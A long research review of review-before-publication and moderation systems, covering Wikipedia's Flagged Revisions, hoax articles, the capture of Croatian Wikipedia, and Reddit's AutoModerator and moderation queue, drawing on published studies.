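As a queue grows, the approved version of a page becomes outdated, which is worst for articles about current events. Some small editions therefore asked developers to let them show readers the newest version by default. That ended the delay but made vandalism visible again, which removed most of the system's benefit.

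The English edition instead limited how many edits needed review. Its editors concluded in 2009 that they could not check edits to hundreds of thousands of articles before publication. They eventually chose to use Pending Changes mainly on pages with few edits but a lot of vandalism. Wikipedia's page on pending changes caveats advises against using it on busy pages, where a long backlog can build up. The policy appears to prevent backlogs, since the English queue was empty on 19 February 2026.

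A review queue can also stop. Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, lets readers suggest changes, which an AI model approves or rejects. In its first months, the median suggestion was decided in about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found no decisions after late April on the pages they examined. By early August, 13,002 suggestions were still "in review", and article text appeared to have stopped changing. The model had also stopped proposing its own edits, so xAI may have paused the whole project. By contrast, when ClueBot NG failed in 2011, vandalism stayed up longer but people could still improve Wikipedia.

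### Effects in 17 language editions

Tran, Champion and colleagues tested whether Flagged Revisions kept bad edits from readers, and whether it made contributors more careful or drove them away. They studied 17 of the 24 editions that had adopted it, leaving out those with too little activity or incomplete records. For each edition they compared the 12 months before the switch with the 12 months after it, using this model:

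Y = β₀ + β_w(wiki × time) + β₁(on) + β₂(on × time) + ε

Y is a monthly outcome, such as the number of edits. "On" is 0 before the switch and 1 afterwards, and the β_w terms allow for each edition's existing trend. β₁ is the sudden change at the switch, β₂ is any later change in the trend, and ε is the remaining error. Because the editions differ so much in size, the researchers measured every outcome in standard deviations of that edition's own monthly figures. On this scale, a clean drop from one constant level to another halfway through the two years would measure about 2. These are the estimates of β₁:

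| Outcome | Unregistered | First-time registered | Returning registered | All editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad edits that readers could see | −1.78 | −1.76 | −0.35 | −1.27 |
| All bad edits | −0.54 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Bad edits as a share of all edits | −0.08 | 0.10 | −0.22 | −0.33 |
| Number of edits | −0.63 | about 0 | −0.29 | −0.32 |

A "bad" edit is one that another editor reverted. Far fewer bad edits by unregistered and first-time users reached readers, and these drops were statistically significant. The share of edits that were bad did not clearly change for any group, so there is little sign that people took more care because someone would check their work. There is some evidence that unregistered users edited less.

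The researchers also examined almost 2 million new users, counting each account or internet address as one user. Before the switch, 67% of registered newcomers whose first edits did not get published returned within 60 days. Using a model, the researchers estimated that this rate fell by about 2% afterwards. But the study counted a single further editing session as a return, so it could have missed a loss of people who would have become regular editors.

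Tran and colleagues conclude that fears of major harm to participation may be exaggerated. That seems right for a typical edition, but the study could reliably detect only sudden changes of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The estimated drop in total edits was smaller, at 0.32 standard deviations, so a moderate loss remains possible. An average over 17 editions is also weak evidence of what happens where newcomers wait two weeks for approval.

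### Why communities resisted

The system declined even though it had strong early support and appeared to hide vandalism with few drawbacks. After a year's trial, German editors voted to keep it by 905 to 362, and Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales wanted every edition to use it. About 25 editions adopted it, but no more of the Wikimedia Foundation's wikis have installed it since 2017, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

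Tran, Take and colleagues looked for the reasons in 67 documents, mostly long discussions among editors, and in interviews with five volunteer administrators, a Polish moderator and a developer at the foundation. The researchers relied on machine translation for several languages, so their account is probably fullest for the English edition. Their method can identify objections but cannot measure how many editors held them.

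Many opponents of Flagged Revisions disliked the hierarchy it created. On most pages any editor could revert any other, but Flagged Revisions let one class of users decide what the public saw. Some feared that reviewers would use this power to protect their preferred versions of articles. Others worried that delays would discourage volunteers, because seeing a correction appear at once is part of their reward.

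Editors also disagreed about what approval meant. The Polish moderator said that the software only required a check for obvious vandalism, but some reviewers held edits to a higher standard. One English editor objected that a reviewer who didn't know the subject would catch only mistakes that any reader could see. A stricter check would require expert reviewers and more time, which would lengthen the queue.

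The software was hard to change. Its original contractors had moved on, and by the time of the interviews one person maintained the code. Indonesian editors voted in 2017 to switch to something like Pending Changes, but the foundation's developers misunderstood the request and made the change only in 2021. On the English edition, a trial continued after editors had decided to end it, which made some of them wary of further experiments.

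Hardly anyone had measured the system's effects. A foundation employee asked colleagues why they thought it was harmful and found a general feeling that it was bad, but no figures. In 2017, Hungarian administrators turned the system off for a while as a test and saw no noticeable improvement in how many users stayed. Evidence like this could have answered the worry about losing newcomers, but it could not have settled whether Wikipedia ought to have a class of approvers, because that dispute was about values.

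### The cost of hiding unfinished work

Review before publication can also keep other people from improving a contribution. *Accept, decline, postpone* (Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker, 2014) examines Articles for Creation, a process on the English edition in which experienced editors review beginners' drafts. The number of lasting articles per new author dropped in early 2011, around the time more beginners began using the process.

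Reviewers assessed about 65% of submitted drafts within a day, so slow reviewing was not the main problem. But Google did not index the drafts, encyclopedia articles did not link to them, and fewer people worked on them than on articles that beginners published directly. Beginners never submitted 29% of the drafts that were more than a year old. The study cannot prove that hiding drafts caused the drop, partly because the beginners who chose this route may have needed more help to begin with.

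Reviewers also had a reason to decline good drafts. Other editors publicly criticised them for approving weak articles, so declining was usually safer. Reviewers twice declined an article about an Emmy-winning television show, which appeared 15 months after its author began it. The Pending Changes guideline guards against this caution by asking editors not to scold a reviewer for accepting an edit that passes the basic checks but has other faults.

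### Oversight and motivation

Knowing that someone will check a contribution can also encourage people to make it. Cosley (2005), in *Mining Social Theory to Build Member-Maintained Communities*, describes an experiment that he and colleagues ran on MovieLens, a film recommendation site where one person had controlled which films entered the database. For six weeks, members could add information about films that others had suggested. The researchers assigned 204 volunteers to six groups, though only 87 contributed. The groups differed in who checked the entries and whether members knew about the arrangement.

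| Who checked | Members knew | People | Contributions | Hijacked entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Yes | 31 | 61 | 41 |
| Nobody | No | 33 | 88 | 21 |
| Another member | Yes | 38 | 130 | 11 |
| Another member | No | 35 | 64 | 2 |
| A film expert | Yes | 32 | 140 | 11 |
| A film expert | No | 35 | 92 | 7 |

Members hijacked entries, adding a favourite film in place of the assigned one, much more often when there was no oversight. People contributed most when they knew that someone would check their work and least when they knew that nobody would.

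The final information in the database was significantly worse without checks. The researchers could not find a clear difference in the quality of members' first versions because it varied too much from person to person. As with Flagged Revisions, there is stronger evidence that reviewers removed bad work than that their presence made people submit better work.

Members were about as effective as the expert at checking. That supports using volunteers to review film facts, which anyone can look up. Cosley cautions, however, that people may insist on experts for harder subjects. He also warns that badly run oversight could discourage people, citing a restaurant directory that told contributors to expect a wait of a week to a few months.

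### When to check first

Cosley, Frankowski and Terveen (2006) compared reviewing contributions before and after accepting them in a field experiment with 197 contributors. Reviewing first made the value of a shared resource grow more slowly, but their model predicts that the resource will eventually reach the same value either way. If so, the choice depends mainly on what happens in the meantime, when readers may see bad contributions or miss good ones.

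In an invented example, new users make 10,000 edits, of which 2,000 are bad. If every edit goes live immediately and people undo the bad ones after half an hour on average, the damage is visible for 1,000 hours in total. If reviewers instead check every edit first and catch all the bad ones, an average wait of two hours delays the 8,000 good edits by 16,000 hours in total. Checking first is worthwhile only if an hour of visible damage is more than 16 times as harmful as an hour's delay to a good edit. With an average wait of 13 days, the damage would have to be about 2,500 times as harmful.

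Undoing bad edits after publication is the better choice for most of an encyclopedia. A silly word in an article about a village does little harm in half an hour, and one click removes it. Good edits are useful immediately, and other people can build on them. Cosley points out that Nupedia, an online encyclopedia with extensive editorial review, produced about 100 articles, while Wikipedia had passed 400,000 by 2005. Review was not the only obstacle Nupedia's contributors faced.

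Checking first makes sense when harm is immediate or permanent. In January 2009 vandals changed the articles on the US senators Robert Byrd and Edward Kennedy to say falsely that they had died. Restoring a page does not correct what readers have already believed or repeated, and it cannot undo the harm of publishing libel or somebody's private address. The case for checking first is even stronger when an AI agent's command would destroy data that has no backup, although a person who approves commands one by one can become a bottleneck too.

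The hardest cases are popular pages in the news. Vandalism there is easy to undo, but thousands of people may see it within minutes, which is a reason to review edits before publishing them. These pages also get the most edits, so they have the longest review queues. The English edition often bars new and unregistered users from editing them, the measure that Flagged Revisions was meant to replace.

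Review before publication is easier to justify when the alternative is excluding people completely. Wikipedia blocks users of the anonymity network Tor from editing, although Tran and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Tor users had made valuable contributions. They suggest letting these users edit again, with a reviewer approving each change. Even a wait of several days would be an improvement for Tor users, if enough volunteers were willing to review their edits.

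## Hoaxes, unwatched pages and captured editions of Wikipedia

Wikipedia's reviewers look mainly for obvious damage, whether they check an edit before or after it goes live, so a false statement in tidy prose with a footnote can get past them. Some of Wikipedia's worst errors lasted for years on pages that anyone could read and correct. That is hard to reconcile with the usual reassurance that somebody will notice eventually. Open-source programmers express the same idea in a saying that the writer Eric Raymond coined in the 1990s, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

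### How long hoaxes last

A hoax article describes a person, place or event that does not exist. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied 21,218 hoax articles from the English edition. In each case, a user created the article, a trusted editor checked it in a process called patrol, someone flagged it as a hoax, and editors discussed it and deleted it. Editors patrolled 80% of all new articles within an hour and 95% within a day.

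The researchers measured how long each hoax survived between patrol and the flag.

| Time since patrol | Hoaxes flagged by then |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | 99% |

The first check caught most hoaxes, but detection then slowed sharply. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. About 200 lasted more than a year after patrol.

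These percentages cover only hoaxes that someone eventually found, so the real share of long-lived ones is probably higher, though nobody knows by how much. When the researchers ran a detection program over Wikipedia's whole history, they found more hoaxes. One was a biography of Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo, which had been on the site for 6 years and 11 months.

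The hoaxes that lasted at least a week had a median of three views a day, but 24 hoaxes collected more than 10,000 views each. Kumar and colleagues found only a weak tendency for hoaxes with more readers to be caught sooner. The rank correlation between daily views and survival time was −0.23, where −1 would mean that hoaxes with more views were always caught sooner. If every reader were equally likely to expose a hoax, one with ten times the traffic would last about a tenth as long on average, but most people who look up a fact do not investigate it.

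### What the survivors had in common

The researchers then picked out 301 successful hoaxes, which had lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day. They compared these with articles created on the same days: hoaxes that failed at patrol, genuine articles that editors had wrongly flagged as hoaxes, and genuine articles that nobody had flagged.

| | Successful hoaxes | Failed hoaxes | Genuine, wrongly flagged | Genuine, never flagged |
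|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 134 | 105 | 81 | 71 |
| Average share of plain text | 71% | 92% | 81% | 58% |
| Median links to other articles per 100 words | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Author had registered within the past hour | 25% | 60% | 25% | 3% |

Failed hoaxes had almost none of the links, references, images and summary boxes of a typical Wikipedia page. Successful hoaxes had many of them and were nearly twice as long as ordinary articles. Genuine articles that editors wrongly suspected of being hoaxes looked less like Wikipedia pages than the successful hoaxes did. Editors seem to have judged truth partly by formatting, which led them to accept well-formatted hoaxes and accuse honest beginners who had not learned the house style.

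Some hoaxers apparently mentioned their subject in other articles before creating the hoax. A genuine subject usually appears in other articles long before it gets its own. The first mention came less than an hour before the article's creation for fewer than 5% of genuine articles, compared with 24% of successful hoaxes. Unregistered users added 45% of the first mentions of hoaxes, compared with 19% for genuine articles. The researchers suspect that many of the unregistered users who mentioned hoaxes were the hoaxers themselves, logged out, but could not confirm it.

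A hoax can last for years without being convincing. An article on the "Bicholim conflict", an invented war, was so elaborate that editors gave it "good article" status, which it kept for about five years. The article on Jar'Edo Wens, supposedly an Aboriginal Australian god, had only two sentences and no sources, yet it lasted almost ten years. Its author posted it in 2005, before Wikipedia had introduced patrol, and probably few people with any reason to doubt it ever saw it. Closer reading would easily have exposed it, but editors had reviewed the Bicholim article and still missed that hoax.

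### People against a classifier

To test how convincing the hoaxes were in themselves, the researchers made 320 pairs from 64 successful hoaxes and 64 genuine articles with similar length, links and formatting. Ten paid raters judged each pair, trying to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They tended to suspect shorter articles with fewer links, although the hoaxes in the test were slightly longer on average.

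A machine learning classifier got 86% of the same pairs right, but it also used evidence that the raters could not see: the author's editing history, earlier mentions of the subject in other articles, and how closely the pages that the article linked to were linked to one another. When the researchers limited it to the article's appearance, it scored 47%, no better than guessing. A patroller can look up an author's history too, so the result is a better argument for showing reviewers that evidence than for replacing them.

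In a separate test, half the articles were hoaxes that had already passed patrol, and the classifier was right 92% of the time. If only 1 in 1,000 patrolled articles were a hoax and the classifier misjudged 8% of hoaxes and genuine articles alike, about 1 in 90 of the articles it flagged would be a hoax. It could still help by ranking articles for people to examine.

A later study, *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023), also found that hoaxes look different from genuine articles, though they contain similar numbers of links. *Hoaxpedia* (2024) described research as still too thin for effective detection, mostly because nobody had assembled a suitable collection of hoaxes to study.

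### Zhemao's Russia

The hoaxes in these studies were mostly single articles, but on Chinese Wikipedia a user known as Zhemao built an entire false history. Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* reports that she created 206 articles and contributed to hundreds more, adding several million words about largely imaginary events. One article described a great silver mine at Kashin, a real town that never had such a mine. In this account, 30,000 slaves and 10,000 freedmen had worked there, and the rulers of Tver and Moscow had fought over it from 1305 to 1485.

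She began writing false histories in 2010, starting with a Chinese official, and moved on to Russia in 2012. The dates of the 206 articles are less certain, because a Vice report quoted in Slashdot's *A Bored Chinese Housewife Spent Years Falsifying Russian History On Wikipedia* places all of them after the start of 2019.

Zhemao claimed on her profile to be a diplomat's daughter with a degree in Russian history. She later wrote that she was a housewife with a high-school education. She could not read Russian, so she ran sources through translation software and invented whatever she could not work out. Each invention left gaps that she filled with further articles, which then served as support for one another. She also used at least four accounts to agree with herself, and other editors mistook them for different people. After a review, editors made one of her articles a "featured article",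 a mark of quality, and volunteers translated it into English, Arabic and Russian.

A novelist called Yifan exposed her in June 2022. While looking for material for a book, he noticed that the Russian articles on her subjects were much shorter or did not exist. A footnote on medieval mining led him to a paper about automated mining in the 21st century. He then asked Russian speakers to check other references, and they found that some of the cited pages and editions did not exist. By 17 June editors had deleted most of the false articles and undone her changes to other articles, but they warned that some damage might remain and that the stories might have spread to other sites.

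Any reader could have followed that footnote without knowing anything about Russia, but the edition's editors usually checked that an article had sources without opening the obscure ones. That habit is also risky with AI-written text, which can pair fluent prose with false citations. Raymond's saying is about the number of eyeballs, and Chinese Wikipedia had plenty, but hardly anyone compared the articles with their sources. Several of the accounts that appeared to approve of the articles belonged to their author.

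### Sending pages to people who know the subject

Other errors need a reviewer who knows the subject. An edit to an established article usually appears on the watchlists of people who care about the topic. But a new article isn't on anyone's watchlist yet, and it joins a queue of pages about everything from football clubs to proteins, where whoever is on patrol has to judge it, whether or not they know the subject.

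Asthana and Halfaker addressed this in *With Few Eyes, All Hoaxes are Deep* (2018), whose title reverses Raymond's saying. They contrasted patrolling new pages with fighting vandalism, work that Wikipedia spreads efficiently among many people and programs. Almost anyone can recognise an insult in an article about a protein, but deciding whether the protein exists and whether it deserves an article takes longer and may require a biologist.

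Asthana and Halfaker's remedy was to sort new pages by subject. Wikipedia already has WikiProjects, groups of editors who tag and look after articles on a common topic. The two researchers organised these tags into a hierarchy of broader subjects and trained a model to predict an article's place in it from the article's words. A patroller who knew biology could then ask for new biology pages. The model was fast enough to label pages as they arrived.

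This is a modest use of automation, since the program only chooses a reviewer, who then judges the page. A mistake usually does little harm, because a misrouted page still gets a reviewer, though perhaps the wrong one. The study tested how well the model recognised subjects, but it did not measure whether specialists caught more hoaxes. It only proposed that better routing would improve review. A careful hoax with false sources in a rare language might fool most specialists too.

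Routing also depends on having someone to send a page to, and Scots Wikipedia had very few such people. Scots is a language of Scotland, closely related to English, and its edition of Wikipedia opened in 2005. In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written a large part of it, starting when he was 12. He often replaced individual words in English sentences with ones from an online dictionary, so the result had English grammar and spelling that no Scots speaker would use. He had also become one of the edition's administrators.

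Unlike Zhemao, he was not trying to deceive anybody. His articles had the right layout, and many of their facts came from the English edition, so there was little reason for a filter or a patroller looking for vandalism to flag them. Volunteers who watch small editions for abuse generally cannot read all the languages involved, and an English speaker who finds Scots slightly odd may reasonably assume it is supposed to look that way. People who supervise AI systems have a similar difficulty when the work is beyond their knowledge.

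His output also improved his reputation. Many online communities treat a long record of surviving contributions as evidence of reliability, as German Wikipedia does when it chooses reviewers. This is sensible if competent people have looked at the contributions. Hardly anyone competent had looked at the ones on Scots Wikipedia, so each unchallenged article raised his standing but was no evidence that he could write Scots.

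The errors were shallow in Raymond's sense, since a fluent speaker could spot them in the first few lines. They lasted because few fluent speakers were reading, and perhaps because those who did had little reason to take on thousands of bad articles alone. Scots speakers began organising repairs once the story became public. In November 2026 the edition still had only three administrators for about 34,000 articles.

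### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

Croatian Wikipedia had editors who knew the language and the history and reported errors, but for about a decade the administrators prevented them from correcting those errors. This is a case of capture, in which a small group controls a community's enforcement powers and uses them for its own ends.

From at least 2011 until 2020, the group gave many of the edition's articles a far-right slant. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes its treatment of Jasenovac, a camp run during the Second World War by the Ustaše, the fascist rulers of a Nazi puppet state in Croatia. The English, French, German and Spanish editions called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave the low death tolls of known Holocaust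 deniers the same weight as the work of historians.

The group used ordinary moderation tools. Administrators blocked critics, including an editor who had pointed out the site's far-right bias and was blocked under a rule against hate speech. One former editor recalled that administrators watched the list of recent changes for edits on gay rights and other progressive subjects, then deleted those edits over points of language or style. According to a steward, one of the elected volunteers with powers across all editions, a leading administrator arranged decisions in private chat groups and installed friendly colleagues. Two of them became checkusers, who can see technical data such as internet addresses and are supposed to use it to detect people running several accounts. One of the two later fabricated such data in his own defence.

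The group also ran fake accounts of its own. A University of Washington summary, quoted by The Signpost, says these made the group's policies appear to have grassroots support. They also helped the group win administrator elections. Someone who appealed to the community, the checkusers or another administrator was therefore likely to face the same people each time.

#### Why the Serbian edition resisted

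The Wikimedia Foundation's *Croatian WP Disinformation Assessment* (2021) called the affair "project capture". It partly blamed the decision in the early 2000s to have separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions alongside a joint Serbo-Croatian one, even though their speakers can understand one another. The separate editions attracted people with national causes. Kharazian and colleagues considered this explanation incomplete, because only one of the four editions was captured.

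| Edition | Articles | Active editors a month | Devices used by readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |

The last two columns are monthly averages since 2016. The researchers interviewed 15 people, including five from the Croatian edition, four from the Serbian one and several with roles across Wikipedia. They concluded that the Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions were less tempting targets. The Bosnian edition had a small audience, and few people search for an encyclopedia in "Serbo-Croatian" or feel much national attachment to one. The Croatian and Serbian editions were both worth capturing, so something else must explain their different histories.

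The Serbian and Croatian editions differed in how easily newcomers could gain authority. A founder of the Serbian edition said he made people administrators after a month of editing and bureaucrats, who can appoint administrators, after two. The edition soon had many people in charge, and no faction could remove the others. One editor said that liberals and right-wingers were roughly equal in number among them. The founders of the Croatian edition gradually left between 2005 and 2007. For a time, one member of the next generation was practically the only active bureaucrat, and promotion depended on knowing the right people.

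The other difference was in written rules. The Serbian edition set out how to remove an administrator who abused the role, and it limited voting in these elections to accounts that were at least three months old and had made enough recent edits, which made it harder to pack a vote with false accounts. It also had detailed rules on blocking. As late as June 2021, the Croatian page about administrators described the job but gave no procedure for removing anyone, and the edition had no blocking policy. Serbia also had an active Wikimedia chapter, a registered charity that promotes Wikipedia. Chapters do not usually decide what articles say, but their public work makes outsiders more likely to notice a takeover.

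Kharazian and colleagues predict from these two differences that a valuable edition is at greatest risk when newcomers cannot gain authority and personal ties take the place of rules, and at least risk when it is open and has formal rules. An edition with only one of these protections should fall in between. The Croatian and Serbian editions fit the two extremes, but the study included no edition with only one protection. With only one captured edition and one that escaped, it is also hard to separate these causes from others, such as the Serbian edition's larger numbers of editors and speakers. Much of the account of the Serbian edition's early years also comes from its founder.

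The Serbian edition was not neutral either, although it resisted capture. The researchers cite earlier work showing that an early version of its article on the 1995 Srebrenica massacre played down the killings, and editors later began fighting over the text. Such a fight is unpleasant, but it means that people who object can still edit.

#### How outsiders intervened

The Croatian edition's problems were public knowledge. Editors opened several public discussions on Meta-Wiki, the site where volunteers deal with matters affecting all editions, under titles such as "Administrator abuse on the Croatian Wikipedia". In 2018 the news site Balkan Insight published an article on how the edition had made a concentration camp disappear. Croatian historians called the encyclopedia unreliable in the article. The group remained in charge for about two more years.

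Wikipedia's structure helps explain the delay. Each language edition chooses its own administrators and writes most of its own rules, and the Wikimedia Foundation's staff rarely interfere. This independence protects editions from distant officials who may not understand a local dispute, but it also meant complaints about administrators normally went back to those same administrators.

Volunteers from outside the group eventually ended its control. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) reports that in November 2020, after a discussion open to Wikipedians from every edition, they banned the group's leader from all Wikimedia sites for inserting disinformation and using false accounts. One participant said that he had an "army" of such accounts. By the end of that year, many of the other administrators had lost their powers. The foundation's assessment, by an anonymous outside expert, appeared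 in June 2021, after the main removals. It documented what had happened and may have helped to settle the matter.

Plenty of people had already found the errors, and some had lost their accounts for pointing them out, so more readers would not have solved the problem sooner. Those who objected needed somewhere to appeal that the group did not control, where people were willing to act against a local majority that was partly fictitious.

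The edition recovered slowly. One editor told the researchers that he could now write about minority languages in Croatia, which he had thought impossible under the old administrators. The new administrators added rules on their own conduct, but a blocking policy was still a proposal in October 2022. One new administrator said that undoing vandalism left little time for writing rules, partly because so many editors had left during the previous decade.

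Volunteers have reported similar trouble on other editions, including the Azerbaijani one. Complaints there described abusive blocks, false accounts, decisions made in private chat groups and articles that distorted the history of the Armenian genocide. The discussion closed in July 2019 with the removal of one administrator, which a steward acknowledged at the time would not be enough.

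## Reddit's rules, filters and moderation queue

Reddit's communities largely govern themselves, much as Wikipedia's language editions do. Whoever creates a community becomes its first moderator and can appoint others. Members cannot vote moderators out, and only Reddit's paid staff, known as admins, can remove the most senior one, according to The Verge's *Reddit is trying to calm moderator fears about rules*.

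For many violations of the site-wide rules, admins may first warn a user, then suspend them for three days, then for seven, and finally ban them permanently, according to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report* (2024). Admins can also ban an entire community, or quarantine it to make it harder to find. They expect moderators to remove and report content that breaks the site-wide rules.

Programs stop a lot of spam on Reddit before any moderator sees it. According to the company's own figures, reported in 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026), they prevent 23 million views of spam a day, intercept about 25,000 posts and comments, and cancel nearly 2 million votes that look fake. But those 25,000 are a tiny fraction of the posts and comments that members write each day, so communities still have to deal with the rest.

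Reddit communities' rules vary widely. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) collected 67,545 different rules from 5,225 communities. On r/relationshipadvice, for example, every post must give the age and gender of the people involved in a fixed format, which a program can check. On r/AskHistorians, moderators expect thorough answers, which only someone who knows history can judge.

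Members' votes also affect which posts and comments people see, but votes are a poor substitute for moderators who know the subject. Gilbert (2023), in *Towards Intersectional Moderation*, recounts that the founder of r/AskHistorians preferred to intervene as little as possible. As the community grew, Holocaust denial and other myths began to get upvotes, and the moderators became much stricter.

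### How AutoModerator works

Many communities use AutoModerator, a program that checks new posts and comments against rules their moderators have written. A rule may look for certain words or links, or for facts about the author, such as account age. Moderators also choose what happens when an item matches. AutoModerator can report it, which leaves it visible and asks a moderator to look at it; filter it, which hides it until a moderator decides; or remove it outright.

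Suppose the moderators of a personal finance community are tired of referral links, which earn money for the person who posts them whenever somebody signs up. They write a rule: if an account is less than a week old and its comment contains the word "referral", remove the comment. These are four comments that the rule might meet:

| Comment | Age of account | Is it spam? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
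| "Get $50 with my referral link" | 1 day | Yes | Removed |
| "Get $50 with my r3ferral link" | 1 day | Yes | Stays up |
| "Get $50 with my referral link" | 3 years | Yes | Stays up |
| "A stranger sent me a referral link. Is it a scam?" | 1 day | No | Removed |

The rule catches the most obvious spam but misses anyone who changes a letter or uses an old account. It also removes questions from newcomers who may be about to lose money. The moderators could exempt comments that contain a question mark, but a spammer could write "Want $50? Use my referral link". They could instead filter the comments into the moderation queue and approve the genuine questions, but these would stay hidden until a moderator got to them.

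Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, studied AutoModerator by working as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewing 16 moderators, including the program's creator. According to a summary in *Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics* (2024), AutoModerator took over menial tasks and spared moderators some emotional strain. But its rules needed regular updates, which added to the work of the few moderators with the skill to make them.

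AutoModerator's mistakes also create work. Input's *AutoMod could help human moderators clean up sites like Reddit* notes that it often deletes acceptable posts because it cannot consider context, and the users who wrote them then have to ask a person to review the decision. *A new sociology of humans and machines*, a 2024 review of research on people and bots, concludes that AutoModerator helps with menial tasks but does not necessarily reduce moderators' workload.

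Moderators have good reasons to use it anyway. They can read a rule, see why it removed a comment and change it the same day. A more sophisticated filter may not give them that control. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes a machine learning model that sent one community's moderators reports of comments it rated as toxic. The moderators asked the researchers to shut it down because too many of the reports were wrong. This is only one anecdote, but the developers of OpenAI's code reviewer also worried about false alarms.

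Moderators usually correct a rule after it has made mistakes. *ModSandbox* (2022) proposed a tool to help them find likely errors before they put a rule into use. Wikipedia's volunteers do something similar when they run a new edit filter in log-only mode.

### Norms that nobody wrote down

AutoModerator can apply only the rules people write for it, but moderators also enforce unwritten norms. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) tried to identify these norms from the comments moderators removed. They saved Reddit comments as people posted them between May 2016 and March 2017, then checked a day later which ones had disappeared. They analyzed 2.8 million removed comments from 100 popular communities.

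For each community, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which comments its moderators would remove. They then ran all 100 classifiers on every comment in the collection to estimate whether each community's moderators would have removed comments from the other 99. The researchers grouped communities whose classifiers tended to agree, sorted the comments in each group by topic, and read examples to work out which norm the comments in each topic broke.

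| Where moderators enforce the norm | Examples of what they remove |
|---|---|
| Most of Reddit | Personal attacks, misogyny, racist and homophobic abuse, controversial views about Donald Trump, criticism of moderators |
| Some groups of communities | Personal anecdotes, promotional links, comments that only say thanks, mockery of religions or nationalities, hostility to immigrants |
| Single communities | On r/AskScience, using high-school science to explain new discoveries |

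A filter for abusive language might catch many personal attacks anywhere on Reddit. But some communities also remove polite, harmless comments such as "Thanks, good point", presumably because they add nothing to the discussion. A filter would need to learn that norm from the particular community.

Most of the norms the researchers found did not match any written rule, and about half of all Reddit communities had no written rules at the time. A newcomer may therefore break a norm they had no way to learn. Moderators can reduce this problem by posting rules and explaining removals, though some expectations are hard to put into words.

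The study is better evidence of what moderators remove than of what members believe. AutoModerator made some of the removals, so those may reflect a crude word list more than anyone's considered judgment. The comparisons between communities also depend on the classifiers' predictions, since the same 2.8 million comments were not posted in all 100 communities.

The norm against criticising moderators is the most troubling, because moderators who enforce it are judging complaints about themselves, as the administrators who captured Croatian Wikipedia did. Some of the removed comments may also have been abusive or off topic, and moderators have to deal with those.

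Communities also differ in how much enforcement they welcome. In *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*, Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024) classified 1.89 million public posts and comments in which members discussed their own moderators. In most types of community, a 3-percentage-point increase in the share of content removed went with a 9-point increase in the share of those remarks that were negative. News communities were an exception. The classifier labeled only about 72% of test items correctly, so the exact figures are uncertain.

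Weld and colleagues also found that members spoke better of their moderators after a community appointed people who already took part in it and continued to do so as moderators. These moderators may have had a better chance to learn the community's unwritten norms.

### The moderation queue

Posts and comments go to a page called the moderation queue, or modqueue, when users report them, AutoModerator flags them or Reddit's own filters hold them back. A moderator can then approve an item, remove it, mark it as spam or ignore further reports about it. For *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 volunteer moderators, who together looked after 408 communities, about how they use the queue.

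The queue matters most for filtered items, because moderators cannot review them systematically anywhere else. Reported items are still visible, so a moderator may come across them while browsing. If nobody checks the queue, a good post that a filter has hidden may stay hidden unless its author complains.

#### What moderators review first

A little over half of the moderators who use the queue said they work through it in order at least some of the time. Some start with the newest items because those discussions are still active, and others start with the oldest because it seems fairer to people who have been waiting. Several check filtered posts first to restore any that a program wrongly caught, while others put users' reports first. One moderator would tell beginners that "Humans are always a priority over machines", but starts with a list that mixes members' reports with posts caught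 by AutoModerator.

The survey's title comes from a moderator who compares reports to smoke alarms. Several alarms close together probably mean a bigger fire, so the moderator looks for clusters of reports, closes out-of-control discussions, bans people if necessary and then returns to the smaller problems. Someone who judges each report separately could decide every one correctly and still miss the quarrel causing the reports. Reddit's queue does little to reveal such patterns, so moderators must spot them from experience.

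#### What the queue leaves out

Over 84% of the moderators said they at least sometimes leave the queue to find more information about an item. Most often they want to read the surrounding discussion, since a comment that looks like an insult may be a joke between friends. They also check the author's history to see whether the offence is a lapse or a habit. One moderator looks at how a person has behaved elsewhere on Reddit, while another refuses to punish anyone for conduct outside the community. Moderators sometimes look outside Reddit too, such as one in a community about books who searches the web to find out whether a cover is real.

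Reddit's newer version of the queue shows part of the discussion and the author's record beside each item, but moderators who use it still leave the queue to look for the same information. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan suggest that these moderators may not know about the features, may not trust them or may prefer another version for careful work. Nearly half of the moderators surveyed still used the old version of Reddit, partly because their favourite extensions work with it.

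#### Collisions and second opinions

Almost three-quarters of the moderators had experienced a collision, in which two people work on the same report without realising it. Most said this was rare, but it happened often in some large teams with permanent backlogs, where duplicated work is especially wasteful. One moderator usually finds out when trying to ban a user whom a colleague has already banned. Others start from the middle or the far end of the queue to avoid collisions. The newer version shows who else is active, but this helps only if the whole team uses it.

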